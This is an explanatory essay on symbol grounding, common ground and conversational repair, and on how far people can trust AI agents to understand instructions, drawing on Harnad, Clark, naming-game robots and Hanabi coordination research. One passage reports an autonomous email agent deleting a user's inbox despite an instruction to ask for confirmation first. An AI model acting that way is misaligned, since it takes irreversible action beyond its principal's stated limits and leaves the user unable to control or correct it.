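# Symbol grounding, shared experience and trust in communication between people and AI systems

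## What does it take to trust that someone has understood you?

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a symbol, such as a word, can mean something to the system that uses it, and not only to the people who read the system's output. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed it in 1990 about computer programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. Psychologists and linguists have long studied the related question of how people in conversation satisfy themselves that they have been understood. Both questions arise when someone gives an AI system an instruction in ordinary language and then has to decide whether to let it do the job unsupervised.

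Suppose a manager says to a colleague on Tuesday, "clear out the old drafts before Friday". The colleague has to work out which drafts the manager means. They are presumably the team's versions of the annual report in the shared folder, not unsent emails or the draft contract waiting for a signature, and surely not the version Maria is still editing. "Old" probably means superseded, whatever the date on the file. "Clear out" could mean delete for good, or move to an archive where someone can later find a page missing from the final version. Most colleagues would fill in nearly all of this without asking, and without noticing that they had done so.

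They can do so because of common ground, which is whatever the parties to a conversation take it that all of them know and accept. Even "She did it" makes little sense without it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* points out, because "she" and "it" get their referents from there. It is not enough that two people happen to believe the same thing. The psychologist Herbert Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, gives the condition in a form that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. A proposition *p* is common ground for a group if there is some basis *b* such that:

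1. each member has information that *b* holds;
2. *b* indicates to each member that every member has information that *b* holds;
3. *b* indicates to each member that *p*.

Suppose *p* is "version five is final" and *b* is a meeting where the manager and the colleague both heard Maria announce it. They saw each other there, and the announcement established that *p* is true. If the manager had learned it from an email and the colleague from gossip in the lift, both would believe *p*, but neither could count on the other knowing it.

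Clark sorts common ground by its basis. Personal common ground rests on what particular people have been through together, like the meeting. Communal common ground rests on membership of the same community, whose members assume that they share certain facts, habits and words. Anyone who has worked in an office knows that a signed contract is no longer a draft, even if the file name still contains the word. In *Using Language*, Clark (1996) adds a still wider layer, human nature. He assumes that adults anywhere have the same senses, notice loud noises as he does, and know about gravity, birth and death. He concedes that he may be wrong about a given person, but the assumption lets him get started. We can call expectations like these shared intuition. These expectations come from similar bodies, lives and cultures, and make some readings of a remark seem obvious and others absurd.

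Suppose the manager now gives the same seven words to an AI agent with access to the folder. The manager is still the principal, the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts and whose instructions it takes. An agent may be a person or an AI system. Most present AI agents run on a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions. Its training text covers office life more widely than any one colleague's career does, but it is less clear what the manager may presume. Clark argues that chatbots have no biography from which to build personal common ground (no siblings, no home town, no hobbies) and belong to no community except that of English speakers. He writes that a nuclear physicist will wonder whether to talk to a chatbot about leptons as to a fellow physicist. The difficulty seems to lie more in the basis *b* than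 in the information. A model may produce good sentences about leptons, or about which office files to keep, but the user has no shared membership from which to infer that it will.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, wrote that her OpenClaw agent, a program that acts autonomously on its user's accounts, had deleted her inbox although she had told it to ask for confirmation first. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the agent had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails. It also gives Yue's diagnosis that the agent lost the instruction during context compaction, when software condenses a long session so that the model can continue from a shorter record. If she is right, the agent did not misread the instruction but no longer had it, and a user who saw only the missing emails could not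 tell which of these had happened.

### Two meanings of "grounding"

The two literatures just mentioned use the word "grounding" differently. In symbol grounding, the system using a symbol has its own connection between the symbol and what it stands for, so no outside interpreter has to supply one. Conversational grounding is how speakers establish together that they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. When the colleague thinks "those drafts", the thought is about certain files whether or not anyone else interprets it, and this is an example of symbol grounding. When the colleague asks "the annual report ones?" and the manager nods, they are doing conversational grounding.

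In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five uses of the word "grounding", including referential and communicative grounding. Referential grounding connects a word to the thing or kind of thing it picks out, while communicative grounding is the process by which speakers check that they understand each other. Either can occur without the other. Two people whose words are firmly tied to the world can still misunderstand each other if one means the report and the other means the emails. A telephone menu does a kind of checking when it repeats the caller's choice and waits for a "yes", but few people would say that the menu means anything by "account balance". The two are still connected, because speakers differ in perception, knowledge and concepts, so the same expression may be tied to the world differently for each of them. Coelho Mollo and Millière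 conclude that speakers therefore have to negotiate a common way of using it.

In natural language processing, "grounding" means linking concepts to a context, often a knowledge base, a set of images or the surrounding discourse, according to *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021). In cognitive science, it means building common ground in order to communicate. The paper argues that the cognitive science definition includes the narrower one and shows what the narrower one leaves out. A claim that a chatbot's answers are "grounded" may therefore mean only that the software looked something up.

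A representation is an internal state of a mind or network that carries information about something. In a language model, the representations are vectors, long lists of numbers, one for each word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the numbers until words that occur in similar contexts, such as "draft" and "version", have similar vectors. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the vector for "draft" carries information about actual drafts or only about how people write when they mention them.

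### The argument from shared experience

Why should a manager be more confident about the colleague than about the agent? A common answer appeals to shared experience, and spelled out in full it has three steps:

1. People with similar experience attach their words to much the same things.
2. That experience also makes a wrong reading look odd, so that one of them notices it.
3. Shared practices of conversation then allow them to correct it.

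Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that two people can trust each other to understand the word "apple" even if one pictures a sweet red fruit and the other a tart green one, because similar sensorimotor, socio-cultural and linguistic experiences ground the word for both. They have bitten into apples, bought them, and heard others talk about them. For harder words such as "love" and "democracy", Rane and colleagues claim only that grounded language is a good place for two people to start clarifying what each of them means.

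Some of what people share in this way may be impossible to put into words. Clark's 1996 chapter gives the example of skiers, who take for granted among themselves the feel of cold wind on the face and of deep snow under the skis. He holds that people who haven't had these experiences cannot understand them. Ordinary words can also mean different things to people with different backgrounds. At the greengrocer's, "fruit" means something sweet and fleshy, while to a botanist it means the ripened ovary of a seed-bearing plant, edible or not.

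Part of Rane and colleagues' argument, which they leave mostly implicit, is that a misreading will look odd. They come nearest to saying so when they complain of "weird" mistakes by AI systems that no human being would make. In the drafts example, the reasoning is roughly that if the colleague thought of deleting every file with "draft" in its name, including the contract due for signature, he or she would realize something was wrong, since no manager could want that. But people may realize this late, and only because of something the other person says. Clark imagines himself on a beach with his son, looking at a shell that he takes for a snail shell and his son takes for a conch. Each believes that they agree. They discover the error only when the father later mentions "the snail shell" and the son asks, "What snail shell?" The example is invented, and how often people catch such errors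 is an empirical question.

This correction is called repair, which means signalling a problem in hearing or understanding and fixing it. Rane and colleagues rely on it heavily. They note that somebody from a region without apples may lack the usual concept but can make that known in conversation, and that a listener picturing a red apple easily switches on hearing that the speaker means a green one. People's concepts don't have to match perfectly, because in Clark's account they ground a remark "well enough for current purposes". For the drafts, what counts as well enough would depend a good deal on whether the colleague can undo the deletion.

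The steps depend on one another. If people's words picked out very different things, there would be more misreadings than they could repair. If misreadings did not look odd, nobody would try to repair them. And a pair who could notice misreadings but not repair them would learn only to distrust each other.

Rane and colleagues apply the argument to AI alignment, where most writing asks how to give AI systems human values. They hold that concept alignment has to come first. Concept alignment is the degree to which two agents sort the world into the same categories and draw the same inferences from them. An Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist both say "motion", but one is explaining changes of quality and the other the paths of projectiles, so they would struggle to agree on anything about it. A small child who sees juice poured from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one believes that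 there is now more of it, so child and adult will have trouble agreeing on fair shares even if both care about fairness. For machines, the paper cites an image classifier that had learned to apply "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. A companion paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky, Ho et al., 2023), makes the point formally for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do. A system that gets people's concepts wrong can also get their values systematically wrong.

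On this view, fluent language does not prove that speakers share concepts. The argument draws on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit, a temporal stage of a rabbit, or an undetached part of one, and all of these fit any behaviour the linguist could observe. Rane and colleagues infer that we should judge mutual understanding by shared conceptual structure, not by the performance of language. If an agent replies "Sure, I'll clear out the old drafts", its reply is consistent with both the correct reading of the manager's request and several disastrous ones.

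They argue that people cannot yet make the same assumptions about an AI system's words as about a friend's. Without shared embodiment and experience, there is more reason to suspect a mismatch, so the standard of proof must be higher than between humans. They think AI systems could meet that standard. Developmental studies might establish, for instance, when children learn to recognise an apple by sight, when they know how one feels and tastes, and when they use the word reliably. Researchers could then test a machine against what one person may reasonably expect of another. Their goal is communication with AI that is "functionally equivalent" to communication among humans.

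Bailey (2023) starts from a similar point but is more pessimistic in *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*, an essay first published in The Conversation. He argues that trust depends both on being able to predict what others will do and on expecting them to act as they should. People are largely predictable to one another because they share the same human experience. AI systems do not share it, and their inner workings are opaque, so he concludes that they fundamentally lack what would make them trustworthy, though he hopes research will change this. Bailey writes about conduct and Rane and colleagues about meaning, and an agent might be reliable in one but not the other. Bailey does not consider whether a long record of good behaviour could make a system predictable without shared experience.

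*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) describes a less demanding usage of "common ground", in which the term refers to operational alignment and doesn't require similar minds or experiences. The manager and the agent would only need to agree on which files to delete and whether they can be restored. Even confirming this much can take work. The paper cites the psychologist Susan Brennan's observation that users of systems with poor feedback often have to do laborious checks themselves.

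### Understood, well informed and honest

On Thursday the colleague reports, "Done. I removed the old drafts and touched nothing else." To rely on this message, the manager must understand it as the colleague meant it, and the colleague must be well informed and honest. The colleague might be misinformed if the archive failed to save. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists the corresponding ways a speaker can fail a hearer: poor, ambiguous or misleading expression; error; and lies or deception.

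Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that a person can understand a message without accepting it. In their example, Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner, and Andy objects that champagne is expensive. Barbara replies, "Joan has money." Andy had thought that Joan was an underpaid junior academic. He understands that Barbara means Joan can easily afford champagne, since the remark would otherwise not be worth making, but he can still doubt it. To accept it, he needs a source who is both competent, meaning that she has genuine information on the topic, and benevolent, meaning that she intends to share it with him.

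Grounding helps most directly with the first of the manager's needs. If the colleague and the manager use "old drafts" for the same files, and have checked that they do, then the report means the same to both. Grounding does much less to make the colleague well informed, because someone can know what "removed" means without knowing whether a file is gone. The exception is the message "I know what you want". The speaker is well informed about that only if they have understood the instruction, and a few questions back and forth can show whether they have.

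Shared understanding does not guarantee honesty. Clark's 1996 chapter describes a father who lures his son to a surprise party by telling him that the neighbours have a new dog to show him. They share a language, a street and an idea of what a dog is, and the lie works because the boy understands it exactly as his father intends.

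## How can a symbol mean something to the system that uses it?

Suppose an office uses a simple program to tidy its shared folder. Whenever the program finds the tag SUPERSEDED on a file, it moves the file to ARCHIVE. If someone replaced SUPERSEDED with X17 and ARCHIVE with Q4 everywhere, in the code and on the files, the program would do exactly what it did before. The tags' meanings therefore matter only to the staff, even if they may say that the program "knows" which drafts are old. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked what a system would need for the meaning of its symbols to be its own.

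### The Chinese Room and the Chinese dictionary

Harnad was criticizing the theory, defended by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn among others, that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. A symbol system in his sense uses arbitrary physical tokens, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer. Explicit rules, which are themselves strings of tokens, combine simple tokens into longer strings based only on the tokens' shapes. The whole system must also be systematically interpretable as being about something. The filing program roughly fits this description, but a thermostat doesn't, because although we can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", that rule isn't written anywhere inside it.

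The definition requires that the symbols can be interpreted but leaves open who interprets them. Harnad illustrates this with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment published by the philosopher John Searle in 1980. Suppose a computer could answer messages in Chinese so well that Chinese speakers could never tell it from a person, even after a lifetime of testing. According to the symbolic theory, it would understand Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines doing the computer's work by hand. He takes in characters, follows the program's rules about their shapes, and passes other characters out. He would understand none of the messages, even though he does everything the computer does. Harnad concludes that the meaning of the symbols is in the heads of the people outside the room, just as the meaning of a book is in the heads of its readers.

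Many critics answer that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper might understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head without understanding any Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about whether this answers the critics. Harnad's own example depends less on intuitions about what it would be like inside the room.

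Harnad considers whether someone could learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where looking up one unknown string of characters only leads to others. He thinks learning it this way as a second language would be difficult but not hopeless. Codebreakers and scholars of ancient scripts manage something similar because they already speak a language, know how often words tend to occur, and can guess what an ancient culture or an enemy government would write about. He thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese this way as a first language, which is closer to the position of a purely symbolic mind. In a footnote he adds that the entire literature of China would help no more than the dictionary, a claim that matters a good deal for the later dispute over language models.

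He did not think every useful program has to solve the problem. If symbol manipulation alone makes, say, an automated dictionary work as well as people want, he saw no reason to demand that the symbols mean anything to the machine. But he suspected that ungrounded programs would make mistakes that revealed their lack of grounding. A program might describe a scene sensibly and answer questions about who did what and why, yet not "know" that a telephone is still there after someone hangs up and leaves the room. Its programmers could add a rule about telephones, but he expected there would always be another case they had not foreseen. This was a fair description of symbolic AI in 1990. It is also a prediction about performance, and a system might stop making such mistakes for reasons unrelated to grounding.

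### Connecting symbols to the world

The standard reply, which Harnad attributes to Fodor, is that symbols get their meaning from being connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad objects that this restates the problem, since in his view making that connection is very nearly the whole problem of cognition. Suppose engineers attach a camera to a symbol system and want its symbol HORSE to stand for horses. The camera produces an array of brightness values that changes with every horse, angle and hour of the day, so the system has to work out which arrays come from horses and which from mules or donkeys. That ability is most of what an account of meaning should explain, and without it the camera only gives the system more symbols.

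This may be slightly unfair to Fodor, because one can hold that a certain causal relation makes HORSE mean horse and leave engineers and psychologists to find the mechanism. But that position gives a condition for meaning without showing how any system could meet it, and Harnad wanted the mechanism.

His proposal starts from the difference between discriminating and identifying. To discriminate is to judge whether two inputs are the same and, if not, how different they are. He argues that this requires iconic representations, which are analog copies of the patterns that objects project onto a system's senses. The system can superimpose one copy on another and detect the mismatch. To identify is to give an input the name of its kind. Iconic representations can't support this because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. The system also needs categorical representations,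 which it forms by filtering the copies down to the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from whatever it might confuse them with.

Neither sort of representation means anything yet. An icon means a horse no more than the image in a camera does, and somebody who reliably produces the sound "horse" when a horse appears has not thereby said that anything is a horse. For that, Harnad holds, the system must combine names into descriptions, which are the symbolic representations of his scheme. His example is "zebra", and a child might learn it like this:

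1. The child sees many horses. By comparing icons she can tell one horse from another before she knows what a horse is.
2. She says "horse" of horses, mules and donkeys, and adults correct her. A neural network adjusts the weight it gives to each feature until the features that remain pick out horses.
3. She learns "stripes" in the same way, perhaps from shirts and awnings.
4. Someone tells her that a zebra is a horse with stripes, which Harnad writes as "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes".
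5. At the zoo she sees a zebra for the first time. The features for "horse" and for "stripes" are both there, and she names it correctly.

Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" from experience can understand "zebra" without ever having seen one, because the word inherits its grounding from the two words that define it. Harnad thought that the rest of a language could be built by combining a set of grounded names with a few logical words such as "not" and "all". "Superseded draft" would also have to get its meaning through a long chain of definitions, since a camera cannot detect that a draft is superseded.

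An old objection to step 2 is that the members of a category may have no features in common. Wittgenstein's example was games, which seem to resemble one another only in overlapping ways. Harnad replies that nobody has yet looked properly for the common features, and that they must exist wherever people sort things by their senses alone, because the sorting would otherwise be impossible. He does not claim that the features are final. People who first learned "gold" from shiny yellow metal had to revise the features when they discovered fool's gold, and a child with the definition above would call a painted horse a zebra.

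He offers two tests of whether a system's symbols have meanings of their own. The system must satisfy the definition of a symbol system, and it must be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He concedes that a system that passed both tests might still lack meaning in the subjective sense, but he thinks that passing them with human-scale abilities is as close as anyone can get.

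### How many words need direct grounding?

Harnad claimed only that some words need grounding in the senses, and his group later used dictionaries to work out how many. *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space*, a 2009 paper on two dictionaries for learners of English, reported a set of about 10% of the words from which a reader could learn all the rest through definitions. The group could not yet compute the smallest such set. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) computed it in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*.

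Suppose a toy dictionary has eight words. "Big" means not small, and "small" means not big. A "stripe" is a line, and a "line" is a stripe. An "animal" is a creature, and a "creature" is an animal. A "horse" is a big animal, and a "zebra" is a horse with stripes. Somebody who knows none of these words can't learn them from the dictionary alone, because the definitions in each of the first three pairs are circular. The reader must learn one word from each of those pairs some other way, for instance "big", "stripe" and "animal". They can then use the definitions to learn "small", "line" and "creature", then "horse", and finally "zebra". Three words are enough, and there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to choose them.

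Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues took a real dictionary and drew an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define. They removed every word that defined nothing, and repeated this until no such words were left. They call the remaining words the kernel. In the toy dictionary, "zebra" goes first and "horse" next, which leaves six words. Within the kernel, they searched for the smallest set of words whose removal would break every circle of definitions, known in graph theory as a minimum feedback vertex set.

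| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The smallest sets contain between 1% and 2% of the words. For WordNet and Merriam-Webster, the figures are only close to the minimum, because finding the exact minimum becomes extremely slow as a dictionary grows. The researchers also ignored syntax and kept only the first meaning of each word as a given part of speech, so the noun "bank" could mean a financial institution or the side of a river, but not both. Definitions are also often loose, such as "a big animal" for "elephant". *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon*, a 2013 paper from the same line of work, describes every dictionary as approximate and at some level circular.

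Most of the kernel is a densely connected core, in which definitions lead from any word to any other. People learn core words young and use them often, but these words are less concrete than the small clusters of kernel words around them. This is slightly awkward for a theory that builds meaning upwards from the senses, since one might expect the words at the bottom of such a structure to be the concrete ones. However, the differences are modest, and every smallest set includes words from both parts of the kernel.

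Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues say that grounding such a set would be enough in principle, though not necessarily in practice. Harnad returned to these sets in *Language Writ Large* (2024), a discussion of language models, and noted that lexicographers write dictionaries for adults, who already know most of the words. Even so, if Harnad's theory is right, a machine might need direct experience of only a thousand or so kinds of thing, and could learn the rest from text.

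### Meaning from the designer or from the system

In step 2 of the zebra example, the child learns what a horse is because adults correct her. Harnad's network likewise learns from icons together with feedback about their names. If an engineer supplies the feedback, the system may have copied the engineer's meaning rather than found one itself. In a 2005 review of fifteen years of work on the problem, the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi set a standard that rules out copying, which they called the zero semantical commitment condition. A solution must not assume built-in meanings or let anyone load meanings into the system from outside. The system may have its own capacities to compute, perceive and act, but it must use these to develop meaningful symbols by itself. They concluded that none of the proposals they reviewed met the condition.

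This requirement helps stop designers from attributing their own understanding to a machine, but it may be too strict. Children learn the word "horse" from people who already know it, and few people conclude from this that the word means nothing to the children.

The AI researcher Luc Steels thought that machines could do without the teacher. In 2008 he published a chapter titled "The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?" His evidence came from robots and simulated agents that developed their own categories and words by playing naming games with one another. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) describes an experiment on colour in which the agents paired a game of telling colours apart with a game of referring to them. In this simplified version, with made-up words and scores, robots A and B look at the same table.

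1. On the table are a red ball, an orange block and a blue cup. A picks the block without telling B. Its one category for warm colours covers both ball and block, so it forms a new category around the block's camera values. It has no word for this category and makes one up, "wabo". B does not know the word and signals failure. A points to the block. B forms a category of its own that fits the block and nothing else on the table, and both robots store "wabo" with a score of 0.5.
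2. The objects change and the robots swap roles. B picks an orange cup from among green and yellow ones and says "wabo". A checks its own category, points to the cup, and is right. Both raise the score to 0.6.
3. A plays with a third robot, C, which says "tupi" for orange things. A stores "tupi" with a score of 0.5.
4. A, which uses whichever word has the higher score, says "wabo" to B and succeeds. It raises "wabo" to 0.7 and lowers "tupi" to 0.4. When many robots do this, small leads grow until nearly all of them use the same word.
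5. The table now holds an orange block and a dark red one. A says "wabo" for the orange block, but B's category is wider than A's and B points to the red one. Both lower the score. A points to the right block, and B narrows its category.

A's pointing is a simple form of repair, so these robots do some conversational grounding while grounding their symbols. Nobody told them where orange ends or what to call it. Within their small world they can discriminate and identify what their words refer to, which is much of what Harnad's behavioural test requires. The designers did supply the cameras, the scoring rule, and a routine for following a pointing arm to an object. That routine seems more like a procedure, which Taddeo and Floridi allow, than a built-in meaning, which they forbid, since a robot can run it without having any category for the object it finds. Steels's claim is therefore fairly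 plausible for colour words on a tabletop. It takes further argument to extend the claim to words like "draft", and to show that success in a game is good evidence of a concept.

### Do invented codes carry concepts?

That second issue is pressing for neural networks, because nobody designs their categories or can simply look them up. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, trained pairs of networks on a game that Lazaridou and colleagues had introduced the year before. A sender sees two photographs of different kinds of thing, say a beaver and a bayonet, with one marked as the target, and sends one of 100 symbols to a receiver. The receiver sees the photographs in random order and has to choose the target. Both get a reward if it chooses correctly. In the easier version, both networks see the same two photographs. In the harder one, they see different photographs of the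 same two kinds of thing, which ought to encourage symbols for beavers in general.

The networks learned to communicate well enough to pick the target almost every time in the same-image game. Bouchacourt and Baroni then examined what the symbols stood for. They measured how similar each pair of photographs was in the sender's internal representation, in the receiver's, and in the original input, which came from a network trained to recognise kinds of object. The sender's and receiver's similarity scores correlated almost perfectly with each other (0.98), but their correlation with the input's scores was only 0.33. Two photographs of avocados, for example, were similar in the input (0.82) but dissimilar for the sender (−0.27). The sender also represented a cabin in a field and a telephone as nearly identical (0.94), though their similarity in the input was only 0.02.

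The researchers also replaced the photographs with random noise. Pairs of networks trained on the same-image game still chose the right target 95% of the time, and pairs trained on the harder game did so 87% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Random noise contains no objects, so the symbols cannot have meant "beaver". When the researchers swapped which of two noise patterns was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. The networks seem to have been comparing the two inputs on some low-level property, with a symbol meaning something like "the one with more of this".

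This does not refute Steels, because his robots had to form a category before they could speak, while these networks only had to tell two inputs apart and could do so in any way that worked. But it does show that two systems can communicate with near-perfect success, and have closely matching representations, without sharing any concept that a person would recognise. The scores alone would not have revealed this. The experiment is also limited because the networks were given ready-made visual processing. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* notes that this was usually true of later models too. That paper also varied the agents' visual processing to study how perception and language shape each other.

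### Conventions that only one pair understands

A code that two agents invent in training may be useless with anyone else. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small game in which two players, Alice and Bob, share all rewards. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob does not. Alice can switch on a light with no penalty, remove a barrier to show Bob the pet with a penalty of 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can then guess the pet, for +10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or decline for 0.5.

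If Alice and Bob both understand that turning the light on means "cat", they score +10 every time. Agents that train together find such a code easily, but in some training runs "on" comes to mean "cat" and in others "dog". When Hu and colleagues paired an Alice from one run with a Bob from another, about half the pairs scored +10 and the rest −10.

Off-belief learning removes the private code by changing what an agent believes about the past. Each agent interprets everything its partner has done so far as if a fixed policy, π₀, had chosen it, but expects both of them to play well from now on. In the basic version, π₀ acts at random. A random Alice would switch on the light equally often for either pet, so for Bob

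P(cat | light on) = P(light on | cat) × P(cat) / P(light on) = P(cat) = ½.

A guess then has an expected value of ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0, so Bob does better to decline for 0.5. Alice can work out that using the light will bring her 0.5, ending the game 1, and removing the barrier 10 − 5 = 5, so she removes the barrier. Hu and colleagues prove that the method has a single solution for a given π₀, so agents from separate training runs should be compatible.

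Hu and colleagues tested off-belief learning on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. A hint names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Players try to build up each colour in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. An earlier agent trained only with itself averaged 23.97 points with its own copy and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. The basic off-belief agent averaged 20.92 with its own copy and 20.85 with agents from other runs. Hu and colleagues then repeated the training, each time using the last policy as the new π₀, so that agents could draw inferences from a partner's choices and do so the same way in every run. The fourth-level agent averaged 24.10 with its own copy and 23.76 with agents from other runs. With a program that imitated human players, it scored 16.76, while an agent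 trained with a rival method, Other-Play, scored 8.55.

Hu and colleagues use "grounded" in another sense, to describe a basic policy that relies only on what the rules guarantee. If a partner identifies a card as green, it is green. The game software enforces that link, however, so by Taddeo and Floridi's standard the meaning of "green" still comes from outside the agents. Off-belief learning prevents agents from adding arbitrary meanings to a signal, but it was not designed to explain how the signal first got its meaning.

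Human players of Hanabi rely heavily on meanings beyond the literal content of hints. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how likely each card played was to fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards, and compared this with how often such plays did fail. Human pairs failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted. For off-belief agents, the difference rose from 1.6 points at the first level to 21.7 at the fifth. When people played with AI partners, the difference was 6.2 points if the partner did not choose hints with the human's next move in mind, and as much as 24.1 if it did. However, two participants supplied over half of the human plays in these games with AI partners. A positive difference does not prove that players shared a convention, since it would also appear if a partner simply tended to point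 out playable cards.

In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), Fukushima and Puphal found that people and agents behave much alike in common situations, such as playing a card straight after a colour hint about it, but differ when a hint about one card is meant to make the partner play another. When people played a card that no hint had touched, just after a colour hint about a different card, they should have failed 69.6% of the time based on the literal information, but they failed only 5.7% of the time. Even the fifth-level agents hardly ever tried this. Teaching probably explains the difference, since these players belong to an online community that publishes its conventions, and newcomers can learn them before their first game. Casual players may well make fewer such plays. Conventions also don't guarantee a better score, since the fifth-level agents averaged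 24.16 points and the human games averaged 18.52.

Researchers usually test for private codes by pairing agents from different runs of the same program, which is only a stand-in for pairing agents built by different companies. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) found this stand-in reliable for Other-Play in a single game, but did not test off-belief learning. Coordinating with people is a harder test, for which Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built artificial partners from more than 100,000 human games of Hanabi. They report in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* that current methods, including off-belief learning, still have great difficulty playing in a way that suits people.

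In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had language models play the cat-and-dog game, with instructions to play well with independently developed partners. Pairs of different models averaged well below the 5 points that removing the barrier guarantees, even though language models learn from what people have written and so could share some sense of which code is natural. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then settled on "on means cat" as the usual one. GPT-5.2, as Bob, called "on means dog" the natural convention. Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the barrier in about 75% of cases to about 5%, although its copies had no consistent code to use instead.

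Results for newer models are mixed. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the barrier more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. When all the agents received the same short text of general principles for coordination, they consistently removed the barrier and took the 5 points, though they never agreed on what the light meant.

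## How do people find and fix misunderstandings in conversation?

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that speaking is only part of communicating, because the speaker and listener must also establish that the listener has understood. On this view, when the manager has said "clear out the old drafts before Friday", the manager has not yet finished telling the colleague what to do. Clark and Brennan discuss a recorded conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?" and Alan says "yeah" before she answers "no". Alan had uttered his whole question in his first turn, but both of them behaved as though he hadn't managed to ask it until Barbara had checked what he said and he had confirmed it.

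### Presentation and acceptance

On this account, each contribution to a conversation has two phases:

1. In the presentation phase, A utters something for B to consider. A assumes that if B gives strong enough evidence of understanding, A can believe that B has understood.
2. In the acceptance phase, B gives evidence that she believes she understands. She assumes that once A registers this evidence, A will believe it too.

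When A stops speaking, B may not have noticed that A said anything. She may have noticed but missed the words, heard the words but not grasped what A meant, or understood. Her understanding can also differ between parts of the same utterance. For example, Barbara apparently thought she had understood the beginning of Alan's question but had heard the end without understanding it, so she repeated the end.

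Some evidence of understanding is more informative than others. The most basic kind is continued attention. If the colleague is reading on a phone, the manager has little reason to think that the instruction was understood. A nod or an "uh huh" is stronger evidence, because the listener could have asked for repair instead. A relevant next turn, such as an answer to a question, is often the most informative, because an answer that doesn't fit reveals the misunderstanding. In a scene quoted by Clark and Brennan, a woman asks Chico Marx where she can get hold of him, and he takes her literally and warns her that he is ticklish. In the drafts example, "OK" would show the manager only that the colleague thinks the instruction is clear, while "OK, I'll leave Maria's version alone" would show part of how the colleague has interpreted it.

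This could go on forever. The colleague's "OK" is itself an utterance, so the manager would have to show that it had been understood, and the colleague would then have to respond to that. Clark and Brennan argue that continued attention and relevant next turns end the regress, because neither needs a separate presentation. When Barbara says "no", she accepts Alan's question and begins the next contribution at the same time.

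People stop checking for misunderstandings once both believe that the listener has understood what the speaker meant well enough for their current purposes. Clark and Brennan call this the grounding criterion. In calls to British directory enquiries, for instance, customers repeated the telephone number back digit for digit more than 70% of the time, but few people would repeat gossip back so exactly. The two people may also have different standards. A father explaining a game to his five-year-old may keep testing the child long after the child is satisfied.

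The criterion concerns what people believe, so two people can meet it and still misunderstand each other. Clark and his son did this on the beach when one was thinking of a snail shell and the other of a conch.

Conversation analysts, who closely study recordings of talk, think that people ask for even less evidence of understanding. According to *Repair* (Albert and de Ruiter, 2018), people assume they have understood each other and carry on until somebody signals a problem. Clark and Brennan object that people with such a low standard would often accept things with little justification. The disagreement is partly about description, since Clark and Brennan count a relevant reply as positive evidence, while conversation analysts count it as an absence of trouble. The two views differ more clearly about silence. If Clark and Brennan are right, a speaker who gets no reaction at all should not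 simply carry on.

### Least collaborative effort

According to Clark and Brennan's principle of least collaborative effort, people try to minimise the work that both of them do between the start of a contribution and the point where both accept it. Older theories of language held that speakers try to produce the shortest expression that a listener can understand without help. The manager could spend ten minutes listing the files to delete by name, but saying "the old drafts" and answering one short question takes a few seconds, so a vague instruction can be more efficient.

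Speakers also leave some of the work to the listener because they are short of time, they make mistakes, and they often don't know what the listener will recognise. One speaker in Clark and Brennan's examples says "that tree has, uh, uh", and the listener supplies "tentworms". The same principle explains why people prefer to correct their own slips, since it usually takes extra turns for somebody else to do it. Mills and Redeker (2023), in *Self-Repair Increases Referential Coordination*, report that this self-repair also helps partners coordinate on how they refer to things, which may be a longer-lasting benefit.

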